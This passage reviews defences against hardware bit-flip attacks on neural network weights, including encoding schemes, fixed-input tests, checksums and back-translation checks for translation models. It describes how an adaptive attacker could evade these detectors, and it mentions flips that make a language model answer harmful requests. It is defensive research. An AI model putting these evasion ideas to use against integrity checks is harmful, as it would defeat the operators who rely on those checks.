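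They report that attacks on protected classifiers need about 7 times as many flips with 4-bit weights and 11 to 12 times as many with 8-bit weights. They calculated these figures without rerunning the attacks, by taking the weight changes that attackers had chosen for unprotected models and counting the flips needed to make them in the new code. With the 7-bit code, turning 0 into −8 takes seven flips, but turning 0 into −7 takes only three and does almost as much damage. An attacker who searched for changes that need fewer flips would therefore need perhaps three times as many flips as before instead of seven.

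The claim of 100% detection depends on the attacker being slow. If the program decodes all the weights every few seconds, it should find an invalid pattern before the attacker has finished. *DeepNcode* gives the shortest attack on 4-bit weights as just over 11 seconds, but it gets this figure by multiplying about 36 flips by a speed of 0.31 flips per second. It should have divided, which gives nearly two minutes. The argument is therefore stronger for an attacker at that speed, because the program has more time to detect the attack than the paper calculated, though a faster attacker would leave less time.

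### Attackers who know the defence

None of these methods has been tested against an attacker who knew about it and searched for flips that would evade it. Huang, Ma and Xie and their colleagues all used random faults, and the flips in the *BitFlipScope* tests were chosen to do damage, not to avoid detection. Tahmasivand and colleagues came closest to such a test when they ran two existing attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a language model answer harmful requests. LM-Fix detected every one, but the flips were not designed to evade LM-Fix.

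*BitFlipScope* criticises LM-Fix for using a single fixed input, which may leave some weights unused and which an attacker could exploit. In a translation model, for example, a flip in the embedding row for a German word that isn't in the test input would not affect the test, unless the model also uses that row to compute its output scores. An operator could make the check harder to exploit by choosing at random from many secret test inputs.

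Checksums can fail in a similar way. If two weights in the same row of W are 0.05 and −0.05, flipping both signs leaves the row sum unchanged, so the test with stored sums passes. The attacker could also flip bits in the stored sum. *DeepNcode* makes this objection to RADAR, an earlier checksum method for image classifiers. RADAR detected 96.1% of attacks, but one additional flip in the checksum could defeat it, so it needs secure on-chip memory for some of its data.

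Each such requirement leaves the attacker fewer bits to choose from. NMT-Stroke already needs dozens of flips in suitable memory cells, and making those flips cancel out in every checksum would be much harder, though how much harder is untested.

### Checks on the translation itself

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that future work check a model's behaviour, for example by asking it questions with known answers, comparing its answers when a prompt is reworded, and tracking numbers and dates. A translation offers more to check than most generated text, because its content should match the source. The table shows what some simple checks could be expected to catch, though none of the studies discussed here tested them on hardware faults.

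| Check | Errors it could catch | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the outputs for different sentences identical? | the fixed sentence from NMT-Stroke, some encoder faults | errors that vary with the input |
| Is the length plausible for the source? | endless repetition, a missing clause | a wrong word |
| Do the source's numbers and names reappear? | a changed amount or date | a missing "not" |
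| Is the output in the right language? | drift from English into Chinese | fluent errors |
| Does a back-translation match the source? | unrelated sentences, missing clauses, some reversed meanings | errors that disappear on the way back |

In back-translation, a second model translates the output back into the source language, and a program compares the result with the original. If a German sentence about the weather were translated as "Try again, fail again, Fail better", the German back-translation would have nothing to do with the weather. A user who knows only the source language could also make the comparison.

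The back-translation should use different weights and preferably a different machine. If one damaged model handles both directions, the same fault can affect both. The model might even translate a wrong word back into the original source word, and the comparison would then find no error.

The main difficulty with back-translation would be false alarms. A second model might translate "These are wonderful times" back as "Das sind wunderbare Zeiten", which shares no word with the original "Es ist die beste Zeit". The program would have to compare meanings instead of words, and automatic measures of meaning don't reliably detect small but important changes such as a missing "not". Back-translation also requires at least one more translation per sentence.

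Ordinary translation mistakes would trigger these checks far more often than hardware faults would. Users still benefit, because they need to know about a wrong translation whatever caused it. A flagged sentence also gives the operator a reason to compare machines.
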